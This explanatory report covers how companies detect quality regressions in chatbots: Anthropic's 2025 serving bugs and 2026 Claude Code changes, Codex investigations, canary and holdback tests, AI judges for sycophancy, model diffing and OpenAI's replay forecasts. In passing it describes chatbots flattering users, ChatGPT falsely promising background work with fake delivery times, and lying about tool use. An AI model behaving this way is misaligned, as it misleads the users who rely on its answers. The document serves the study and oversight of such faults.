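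OpenAI began investigating reports of strange answers at 23:40 UTC and identified the problem within seven minutes. It declared ChatGPT normal at 07:14 UTC, about seven and a half hours later. Gizmodo gives the end as 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, nine hours after that, but it may have misread the time, because 07:14 UTC was 11:14 p.m. in California.

OpenAI doesn't say when it deployed the optimization or whether it tried it on a canary group first. A canary could have caught this fault with a crude measure, such as the share of words that aren't in a dictionary, but only if it included the affected GPU configurations, because the new code worked properly on the others.

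### Three bugs at Anthropic in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a validation process that combines benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics with spot checks by engineers and a first release to small "canary" groups. Three bugs still reached users in August 2025. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimizations, so engineers have to check every change on all three.

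On 5 August, a routing bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, the ability to read a million tokens at once. Those requests got worse answers. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted, while the rest saw nothing unusual.

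On 25 August, a faulty setting on the TPU servers began to corrupt some replies. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might have obvious syntax errors. In its first notice, which Willison quotes, Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Claude Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August when it rolled back an update to the serving software. The dates match those of the corrupted output. Sonnet 4 had the same fault until 2 September.

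A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, was harder to find. Claude's serving code ranks the possible next tokens and picks among the most probable. On TPUs it does this across many chips, and the compiler had converted some of the calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. The two kinds of calculation rounded differently and could rank different tokens highest. When that happened, the most probable token was sometimes dropped. After "The capital of France is", for instance, "Paris" might be dropped, and the model would have to pick from the remaining tokens.

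Anthropic had found a case of this in December 2024 and deployed a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

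Anthropic found the affected models one at a time. It rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. On 9 September it announced in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two separate issues. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, where users had reported matching problems. It could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

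### Why detection took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation near the end of the month. The company reacts far faster when a fault produces errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that errors began at 00:50 UTC on 22 September 2026, the first public notice followed at 00:57, and the fault was over by 02:10.

Anthropic says noisy evaluations were one reason the 2025 bugs passed testing. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can pick a wrong token and still complete a test task correctly. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported, and without examples they struggled to reproduce the bugs. An AI judge can read conversations that staff may not, which partly solves this problem. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms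 at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

The routing bug affected so few requests that averaging over all traffic diluted its effect, as happens with faults in long conversations. If, for example, 20% of answers from the right servers are poor and 30% from the wrong ones, a team would need nearly 4 million graded answers per group to detect the initial fault in overall traffic, but only about 290 if it sorted the answers by type of server. The team would need to record which server produced each answer and think of sorting by it.

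Anthropic doesn't say which of the three faulty changes went to a canary group, what it measured there or for how long. The case therefore shows that a company that uses canaries can still miss such bugs, but not that a canary couldn't have caught them. A count of Thai and Chinese characters in answers to English questions would have revealed the corrupted output. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

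### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

About six months later, Anthropic again investigated complaints that Claude had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The models and the system that serves them were working normally.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default,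 and on 7 April it restored high effort. The company had measured the loss beforehand but misjudged how much people would mind. In a canary release judged by latency, the change would have looked like an improvement.

The second fault came from an attempt to save users money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recently processed text, which makes follow-up requests cheaper, but the cache expires when a session sits idle. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team as saying that resuming a very long session after an hour could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance. On 26 March, Anthropic deployed code meant to delete old reasoning once when someone resumed an idle session. Because of a bug, the code also deleted reasoning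 at every later turn and left only the latest block. Claude kept working but lost track of its reasons, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and daily use by staff had all missed the bug. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added a length limit to the system prompt because the model tended to be wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on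 20 April. The company doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, so the drop could be due to chance, though that is less likely because it appeared in both models.

### Why the complaints didn't identify the cause

Only two of the three changes overlapped, the lower effort and the caching bug, from 26 March to 7 April, although InfoQ describes all three as overlapping. The length limit took effect six days after the caching fix. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked to Anthropic like broad, inconsistent degradation.

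Outsiders could show that something had changed, but had trouble showing why. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, expressed thanks for a detailed analysis and pointed to, among other things, a change that hid the model's reasoning from the screen but, he said, didn't affect the reasoning itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also said it had announced changes in its public changelog, but readers can't tell from a list of changes which one made a session worse.

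Independent benchmarks have the same limitation. MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* puts the smallest detectable change at about 13.8% for 50 tasks, 4.8% for 350 and 2.3% for 1,400. The length limit was live for four days, or about 200 tasks, too few to detect a 3% drop. In early 2026 the tracker showed a significant fall of about 4% over a month, as qwesr123 pointed out in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. Thariq Shihipar, of the Claude Code team, wrote in the thread that the team had introduced a fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. To lower the month's average by 4%, a fault that lasted two or three days would have had to cut scores on those days by 40% or more. The fall therefore probably had another cause or was mostly noise.

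Complaints also depend on somebody reading the output. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with Claude Code directly, but that in automated pipelines the damage may not show up until three tasks later.

### Staff who use a different version

Many software companies have their employees use a product before customers do, which is called dogfooding. It resembles a canary release with unusually attentive users, but it works only if employees run what customers will get. At Anthropic, two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug. One was an internal test of how servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the public build, and took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

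OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its coding tool Codex. Complaints rose around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, but the team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or its main product metrics. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, written with the Codex team, Tibo (2025) describes how OpenAI moved all employees to the same setup as outside users. It also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a change on for some users and off for others), so there were fewer differences that might explain the complaints.

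The team then improved Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it. They ran evaluations on every type of hardware and built models to test whether the hardware, the program version or the time of day predicted how many users came back. The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, the data on returning users gave this finding some support, and OpenAI took those machines out of service. The engineers also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions.

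Tibo reports no single fault large enough to explain the complaints. Part of the cause was a change in how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the model's memory, Codex summarizes it and starts afresh from the summary. This happened in a growing share of sessions, and evaluations confirmed that performance falls with each summary. A canary and its control would both have had this problem, since it came mainly from longer conversations and not from the latest version.

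At least one fault remained after the investigation. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer John Zachary Fitch, public releases of Codex from 1 October 2025 contained a security routine that deleted certain settings before the main program started. On some computers, the programs that Codex ran then couldn't find fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones instead, without any error message. One of his tests took 11 times as long. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day and thanked him in its release notes. The fault slowed users' programs but didn't change what the model wrote, so it wasn't a semantic regression. But it appeared only in release builds on computers set up in particular ways, so even an employee running the public version might never have encountered it.

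### A holdback group for each change

A company can find out which change lowered quality by keeping a separate, randomly chosen holdback group for each one. Suppose Anthropic had left 5% of users on high effort after 4 March and, in a second random draw, 5% on the old caching code after 26 March. In a week when both changes were live, 7% of users with both might complain, compared with about 5% of those still on high effort and 6% of those still on the old caching code. Lower effort would then account for about two percentage points of complaints and the caching bug for about one. The method works even when changes overlap in time, because the draws are independent and the other change therefore affects both sides of each comparison almost equally. Anthropic could also have separated the effect of the length limit from that of the new model by giving some users Opus 4.7 without the limit.

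This approach doesn't require anyone to remember what the company deployed and when, and remembering that is becoming harder. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and that the team says nobody has a complete picture of it.

Holdback groups don't work for every change. A load-balancing change moves traffic among all the servers, so it also alters conditions for the control group. Some faults result from two causes together. If engineers had isolated and reversed the load-balancing change of 29 August, misrouted requests would have fallen from 16% back toward 0.8%, but the routing bug would have remained. Faults that occur only in special conditions are also easy to miss. The caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and engineers would have had to suspect idle time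 before thinking to compare those sessions separately.

Tracing faults through holdback groups is also harder when a company makes many changes. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in which Anthropic's engineers added nearly 200 feature flags. With a holdback group for each flag and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about ten harmless changes would look harmful. Each holdback group also keeps another variant of the product in use. OpenAI removed flags from Codex to reduce that kind of complexity, and Anthropic's experiments had concealed a bug from its staff. A company would do better to reserve holdback groups for the changes most likely to affect the model's answers.

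### Whether Anthropic's remedies would have worked

After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised soak periods, gradual rollouts and a broader set of evaluations for any change that might make the model less intelligent. It also promised to run evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more employees use the exact public build. This is good evidence for the view that staged rollouts can detect such faults, because the engineers who knew most about them chose standard release practice as part of the fix. Whether that practice would have caught the earlier faults depends on what the company would have compared during the soak period.

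| Fault | Days until a fix or rollback | Comparison that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 30 | Quality of answers by type of server |
| Corrupted output | 8 | Characters from unexpected alphabets |
| Compiler fault | About 18 | Token choices for each model and batch size |
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 | Success on hard tasks, weighed against waiting time |
| Caching bug | 15 | Cache use in resumed sessions |
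| Length limit | 4 | Success on a large set of coding tasks |

The caching bug best supports the view that canaries can detect such changes, because it left traces in ordinary operational data. Each time it deleted reasoning, the stored text no longer matched the conversation, so the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some customers ran out of their usage allowance early. A canary that compared cache use might have exposed the bug within a day or so, although the display experiment would have made the difference smaller.

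A soak period would have helped less with the other two changes to Claude Code. Anthropic already knew that lower effort reduced intelligence somewhat, and kept the change for a month while complaints came in. The length limit was meant to shorten replies, so a canary would have shown it working as intended. Only a large set of tasks with checkable results could have revealed the 3% drop, and such a test doesn't need live users.

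After the bugs of August 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on live systems and better tools for investigating user reports. That work may be why it could immediately confirm in spring 2026 that its serving system was sound. But the new faults were in Claude Code's own software and settings, and at first neither the company's evaluations nor its internal use reproduced them. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults.

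The April 2026 remedies do not appear to have faced a comparable public test yet. In July, Cat Wu told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team did not have complete confidence that a change to the system prompt improved results, although it ran large sets of evaluations to avoid regressions. The team was also adding tests for behavior that annoys users, such as Claude Code telling them it is time to go to sleep, but these did not yet cover everything. A designated owner must now approve every change to the prompt. The team had also cut the prompt by 80% for its newest models, a far larger edit than the length limit. A comparison with users who kept the longer prompt would show how well the new controls work, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

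The project with nearly 200 flags had the most favorable later result. In August 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes to make the claude.ai website and desktop app faster. They put risky changes behind flags and gave the riskiest to employees first. According to Help Net Security, the company says none of the changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. But the engineers were improving speed, which they could check by counting processor instructions. The quality of advice or code can't be measured that way, and a 3% loss of quality might not have registered as an incident.

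## Using AI judges to read live conversations

Somebody has to read conversations to find out whether a chatbot's advice has become worse. If an AI judge does most of the reading, engineers can compare the share of conversations it labels as flattering between the old and new versions, as they do with any other canary metric.

### A canary that measures meaning

Such a canary would work as follows:

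1. The company randomly assigns users to the new version or the control and draws a random sample of conversations from each group.
2. Software removes names, addresses and other identifying details, and hides which version wrote the replies.
3. An AI judge labels each conversation against a written standard.
4. People label a subsample by hand, also without knowing the version.
5. The company uses the hand labels to correct the judge's figures for each version separately.
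6. It compares the corrected rates and holds the release if the new version exceeds a limit set before the test.

An AI judge's verdicts depend heavily on the written standard it is given. When Anthropic measured sycophancy in personal guidance, its classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. The reply that called the food truck plan courageous would fail the praise criterion and probably the frankness one.

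*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer standard with seven rules for sycophancy. Suppose a manager is sure that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot should keep saying that there is no proof of intent if the manager merely insists, but change its position if the manager produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. A cruder standard that treats every change of position as sycophancy would count that justified correction as a fault.

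Hand labels can show that an apparent change came from the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags flattery in 100 of 1,000 conversations with the old version and 120 of 1,000 with the new one. People read some of the flagged conversations and agree with 90% of the flags on the old version but only 75% on the new one, because its warmer tone causes more false flags. They also find flattery in 3% of the unflagged conversations they read from each version. The corrected rates are 0.100 × 0.90 + 0.900 × 0.03 = 11.7% for the old version and 0.120 × 0.75 + 0.880 × 0.03 = 11.6% for the new one, so the apparent rise disappears. However, estimating that 3% precisely takes a lot of reading. If people read 100 unflagged conversations and find flattery in three, the true share could be from under 1% to over 8%.

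### How well judges agree with people

Percentages of agreement can look impressive when a behavior is rare. If two raters each picked a random 10% of conversations and called them flattering, they would agree on 82% of all conversations by luck. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

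Kappa is 0 for raters who do no better than chance and 1 for raters who always agree. In this example, 86% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.22.

On yes-or-no questions, good AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers several kinds of undesirable chatbot behavior, the judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether a reply suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o matched the majority of three annotators in 81.5% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 75.2%. This second comparison somewhat favors the judge, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes.

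AI judges agree with people less often when the behavior is less explicit. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), GPT-4o's labels matched people's in 98% of debates, where the chatbot either gives in to a stated opinion or doesn't. They matched in 86% of ethical cases and in 81% of conversations where the user's question rested on a false assumption. Flattery about a business plan is probably more like the last two kinds of conversation.

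People also agree much more on whether a reply is sycophantic than on how sycophantic it is. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports an average kappa between pairs of human raters of 0.58 for yes-or-no judgments but 0.21 for scores from 1 to 5. Its AI judge reached a kappa of 0.78 against the human consensus, but on only 73 responses, nine of them sycophantic, so the true value could be as low as 0.42. A judge that called none of these responses sycophantic would still have agreed with the consensus on 88% of them.

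Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their judge's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. This is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it sounds, because the scale had only four levels. A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

A team running a canary needs to know both how often its judge misses sycophantic responses and how often it flags acceptable ones. The percentages in *PersistBench* (2026) imply that its judge caught 25 of 31 sycophantic responses but also flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones. With those error rates, a team would need about 4,700 conversations per group to detect a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 15%, about seven times as many as with a perfect judge. A judge may do better on live conversations, because a benchmark designed to provoke sycophancy probably contains more borderline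 cases than ordinary traffic, but a team would have to check that.

Other judges mostly err by being too lenient. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests AI tutors, researchers reviewed 530 cases where two judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520. They also checked 100 cases where the judges agreed, and found sycophancy in 10 that both had passed. A team using two judges could therefore take a closer look at any conversation that either one flags.

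When an AI judge and a person disagree, the person may be the one who is wrong. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a judge with web access to check factual claims in replies to realistic prompts, and people agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more of the real errors than people had. A judge that can look things up may assess honesty about checkable facts better than a hurried person does, but it has no such reference for deciding whether praise is excessive.

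### OpenAI's search for unknown faults

An AI judge with a written standard can find only the faults that somebody thought to write down. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched for faults nobody had listed. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations and looked for signs that the user's mood had worsened. When they found some, they considered whether ChatGPT had caused the change and quoted the evidence. The system then grouped similar diagnoses to reveal patterns.

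Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to take the next step instead of taking it. An AI judge that read one reply at a time might have found nothing wrong with most of these replies.

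The judges also found known differences between models without any hint of what to expect. They found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, and that its problems more often concerned its tone, which was less colloquial. They rated GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions, keeping a conversation flowing and being honest and correct. These findings matched social media comments and OpenAI's reports, and they stayed statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

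This is good evidence that judges can notice a change in character from conversations alone. But it falls short of a canary test because Sheahan doesn't say that OpenAI assigned users to the models at random. People who used GPT-4o may have talked about different things from those who used GPT-5. The changes were also large enough for the public to notice, and a canary release has to detect smaller ones.

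Stronger models were better judges. On a test set that human experts had labeled for severity, GPT-5 matched the experts' labels more closely than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and o3 matched them more closely than its predecessor, o1. GPT-5 also had the best balance between catching faults and avoiding false alarms.

OpenAI hasn't published the judges' error rates on ordinary traffic, the share of conversations in which sentiment worsens, or the share of violations that the search misses. Faults were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, where a larger share of the judges' flags would therefore be false alarms.

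Checking only the conversations where sentiment worsened would also miss many violations, even if violations are twice as likely in those conversations. If sentiment worsened in a hypothetical 10% of conversations, they would contain only about 18% of all violations.

### Why that search could miss flattery

A flattered user usually has no reason to become upset. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more than the candid one. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, and that most people who acted on such beliefs continued to hold them.

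The user's mood may even improve as the chatbot's behavior gets worse. For example, someone who starts a conversation annoyed may end it satisfied because they argued until the chatbot gave in. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback.

A search that starts from worsening sentiment could therefore have missed the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the update had reduced the share of conversations with worsening sentiment from 10% to 8%, the judges would have had fewer conversations to examine, and the new version would have looked like an improvement. Sheahan reports faults that users apparently hadn't noticed, but the judges examined those conversations only because something else suggested distress. In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift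 card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged it because the message itself expressed distress, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

A judge with an explicit sycophancy standard doesn't depend on the user's mood, so it can mark the praise for the food truck plan as excessive even though the woman thanked the chatbot for it. OpenAI could probably have used such a judge in April 2025, because GPT-4o itself later matched human majorities about four times in five, and OpenAI had more than enough traffic to make up for the errors. An open-ended search would have been harder then. Sheahan concludes that even o1, about a year old when OpenAI published the study, had not been capable enough for this kind of auditing.

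### Comparing two versions without a list of faults

Some faults are neither on anyone's list nor visible in users' reactions. To find these, a company can have a language model compare the replies of two versions and describe how they differ. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, automated this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' replies and proposes scales on which they differ, such as formal to friendly.
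2. Two cheaper judges decide which reply in each pair is higher on each scale. They do this twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.
3. The program drops scales on which the judges rarely agree or the models hardly differ.
4. It looks for new scales in the pairs that the existing ones can't tell apart, and repeats the process.

The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama used more humor and formatting and commented less on ethics. Using the scales it had found, the program correctly identified which model wrote a reply 80% of the time, compared with 72% using a fixed list of ten common traits. It was much less accurate at predicting which reply people preferred, at 61%.

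An earlier project asked 200 people to compare GPT-3.5's answers with answers written by humans. VibeCheck found most of the differences they noticed, such as GPT's formal tone and longer answers, but missed that GPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the GPT model that proposes VibeCheck's scales has the same weakness and so fails to detect it.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved on the method. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model describe the differences within each pair of replies. A program grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. The results depended on how visible the difference was:

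- **Risky financial advice.** The researchers compared a small Qwen model with a copy that had further training on risky financial advice. The method found the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the test cases. The copy's replies were also about a seventh as long, so the change was hardly subtle.
- **A hidden assumption.** A copy of Google's Gemma model had learned to assume that every user was a woman. The method missed this, because ordinary prompts seldom gave the model occasion to show it.
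- **Two versions of a commercial model.** A preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of replies, against 0.7% for the stable version, and equations in 11.1%, against 5.2%. The method noticed both changes, which Google had not documented, and the researchers confirmed them by counting.

The Gemini comparison is the closest to a real release. It shows that the method can detect an unannounced change between versions, but the change was in formatting, which is easier to see than a change in judgment. Kempf and colleagues note that they could check the differences they found but could not count the ones they missed.

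Both methods need two replies to the same message, but each user in a live canary gets only one version. A company could compare large groups of unmatched conversations, which adds noise, or generate the missing replies offline. Someone would then have to sort harmful differences from harmless ones. For a worrying difference, the team could write a standard and use a judge to measure how often the difference occurs. The team should use fresh conversations for this step, because if the list of hypotheses is long, some will fit the first sample by chance.

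### Judges that share the chatbot's biases

A judge may overlook mistakes that it would make itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

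Using another company's model as the judge should help, but Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Their experiment tested knowledge in older models, so the size of the effect on sycophancy is unknown.

In a canary, this bias matters most if the new version resembles the judge more than the old one did, which could happen if developers trained it with scores from a similar judge. Style can reveal which model wrote a reply even when the version's name is hidden, so the company still needs the separate hand labels for each version. Judges also make odd mistakes that people can spot. *ELEPHANT* (2025) notes that GPT-4o sometimes counted advice to "be empathetic" as emotional validation because of the word. Such a judge could wrongly rate a new version as more sycophantic because it used the word more often.

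### Privacy, missing users and cost

Privacy rules limit human checking of the judge's labels. Anthropic checked only a small number of its sycophancy labels by hand, using conversations that people had shared through the feedback button and given permission to review. People who send feedback aren't typical users, so the judge's error rate may be different on other users' conversations. A company could instead ask a random sample of users for permission, though those who agree might still differ from those who refuse.

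OpenAI's search left out users whose settings don't allow the company to use their data to improve its models. If the same kinds of people are left out of both groups, the comparison is still fair for the remaining users, but it won't detect a fault that mainly affects those who opt out. Outsiders usually can't check the results because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers generally can't share private conversations with independent researchers.

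Cost is a smaller problem, at least for common behaviors that take only a few thousand conversations to measure. For rare ones, a cheap program can choose what the expensive judge reads. Sharma and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard irrelevant conversations and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 to classify the rest. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If the larger one caught 80% of those, the two together would catch about 72%. OpenAI's LASER method similarly combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick conversations worth evaluating. This saves the most on faults that the cheap program can recognize, so a company would still want to read some randomly chosen conversations.

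### Disagreement about good character

People want different things from a chatbot, and OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that no single default personality could suit all its users. Even readers with a written definition of sycophancy sometimes disagree. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators, two of whom had helped write the paper, agreed on 86.1% of final verdicts about 48 conversations.

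A company can run a canary without everyone agreeing on the ideal character, but it has to choose specific faults, describe them in writing and apply the same description to both versions. Most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't tell someone with paranoid delusions that he is thinking clearly. In borderline cases, though, the judge's verdict depends on how the company defined the fault, and a precise figure for flattery can hide that choice.

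A standard that covers only flattery can also push a chatbot toward coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore separately score whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user feels, without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions. The eight models they tested tended either to give in under pressure or to become cold when told to put accuracy first. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 suggest a similar trade-off. It was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in early A/B tests, but the judges in Sheahan's study found fault with its tone more often. A canary that measured only sycophancy would have missed those complaints about tone.

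## Replaying past conversations through a new model before release

A company can get two versions' replies to the same message by taking conversations that people had with the old version and having the new one answer them. OpenAI does this before some releases and calls it deployment simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) outlines the method, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on four releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). This method resembles Hanchung Lee's proposal to test new versions on a copy of real traffic.

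### How a replay works

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of users' messages from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message, discards everything after it and removes identifying details.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
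4. OpenAI adds any new finds to its list of behaviors, fixes the instructions that an AI judge will follow for each one, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judges grade real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a woman had told last week's version of the chatbot about her plan for a food truck, and it had asked how much she could afford to lose. To test a new model before release, OpenAI would keep her message, delete that reply, and have the new model write its own. If the new model praised her rare courage, a judge could flag the praise without her ever seeing it.

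Few safety tests include anything like the fifth step, which checks a forecast against what happens after release. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies can be checked this way, but a score of 92% on difficult prompts can't, because it doesn't predict how often problems will occur in ordinary use. The same judges grade replies before and after the release, so if a judge misses a fault, both the forecast and the measured rate will be too low, and the forecast will appear to be confirmed.

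### Replay compared with a canary release

A replay exposes no users to the new version, so a company can run one on every candidate, including those it considers too risky to release. Users also don't rate the replayed answers, so a flattering model can't score well by pleasing them.

Both versions can answer the same messages, so a difference between their replies can't come from a difference in users or subjects. A replay also requires fewer conversations than a canary. Suppose the old version flatters the user in 10% of conversations. The new version stops flattering in 3% of all conversations but starts in another 8%, which raises the rate to 15%. Detecting that rise would take about 680 conversations each for a canary and its control, but only about 340 for a replay, with both versions replying in each.

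The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the woman would have objected, thanked the chatbot or regretted the investment. Nor can it reveal faults that take a long conversation to develop. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and their tone may carry over into the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

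A canary also tests the software that will serve the new model, which a replay on separate software does not. Such a replay would probably have missed the bugs that corrupted Claude's answers on particular chips in August 2025. Past conversations may also lack the kinds of requests people will make of the new model, especially if it comes with new features.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. They left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 behaviors, such as harassment and lying about tool use.

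They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was to use OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. That set covers nine of the behaviors, all kinds of forbidden content. The other method was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

The simulation did better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Across three model changes, there were 13 cases in which one of the nine behaviors changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. In all five cases where only one method was right, that method was the simulation. If the methods were equally good, the same one would be right in all five about one time in 16, so the difference could be luck. Three of the five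 cases concerned extremist content. The difficult prompts had produced no failures of that kind from any model, so they predicted no change.

OpenAI reports that forecasts of the actual rates had a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a 1.5-fold error means forecasting 15 or 6.7. But the rates for GPT-5.4 in the paper's appendix imply that reusing GPT-5.2's figures would also have given a median error of about 1.5-fold.

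The simulation also showed no overall advantage over assuming no change in a formal test, which scored each forecast by how surprising the actual counts would be if the forecast were true. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would count as good evidence in its favor). OpenAI's announcement and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* both omit this result. The Decoder's article reports the 12 of 13 as 92%.

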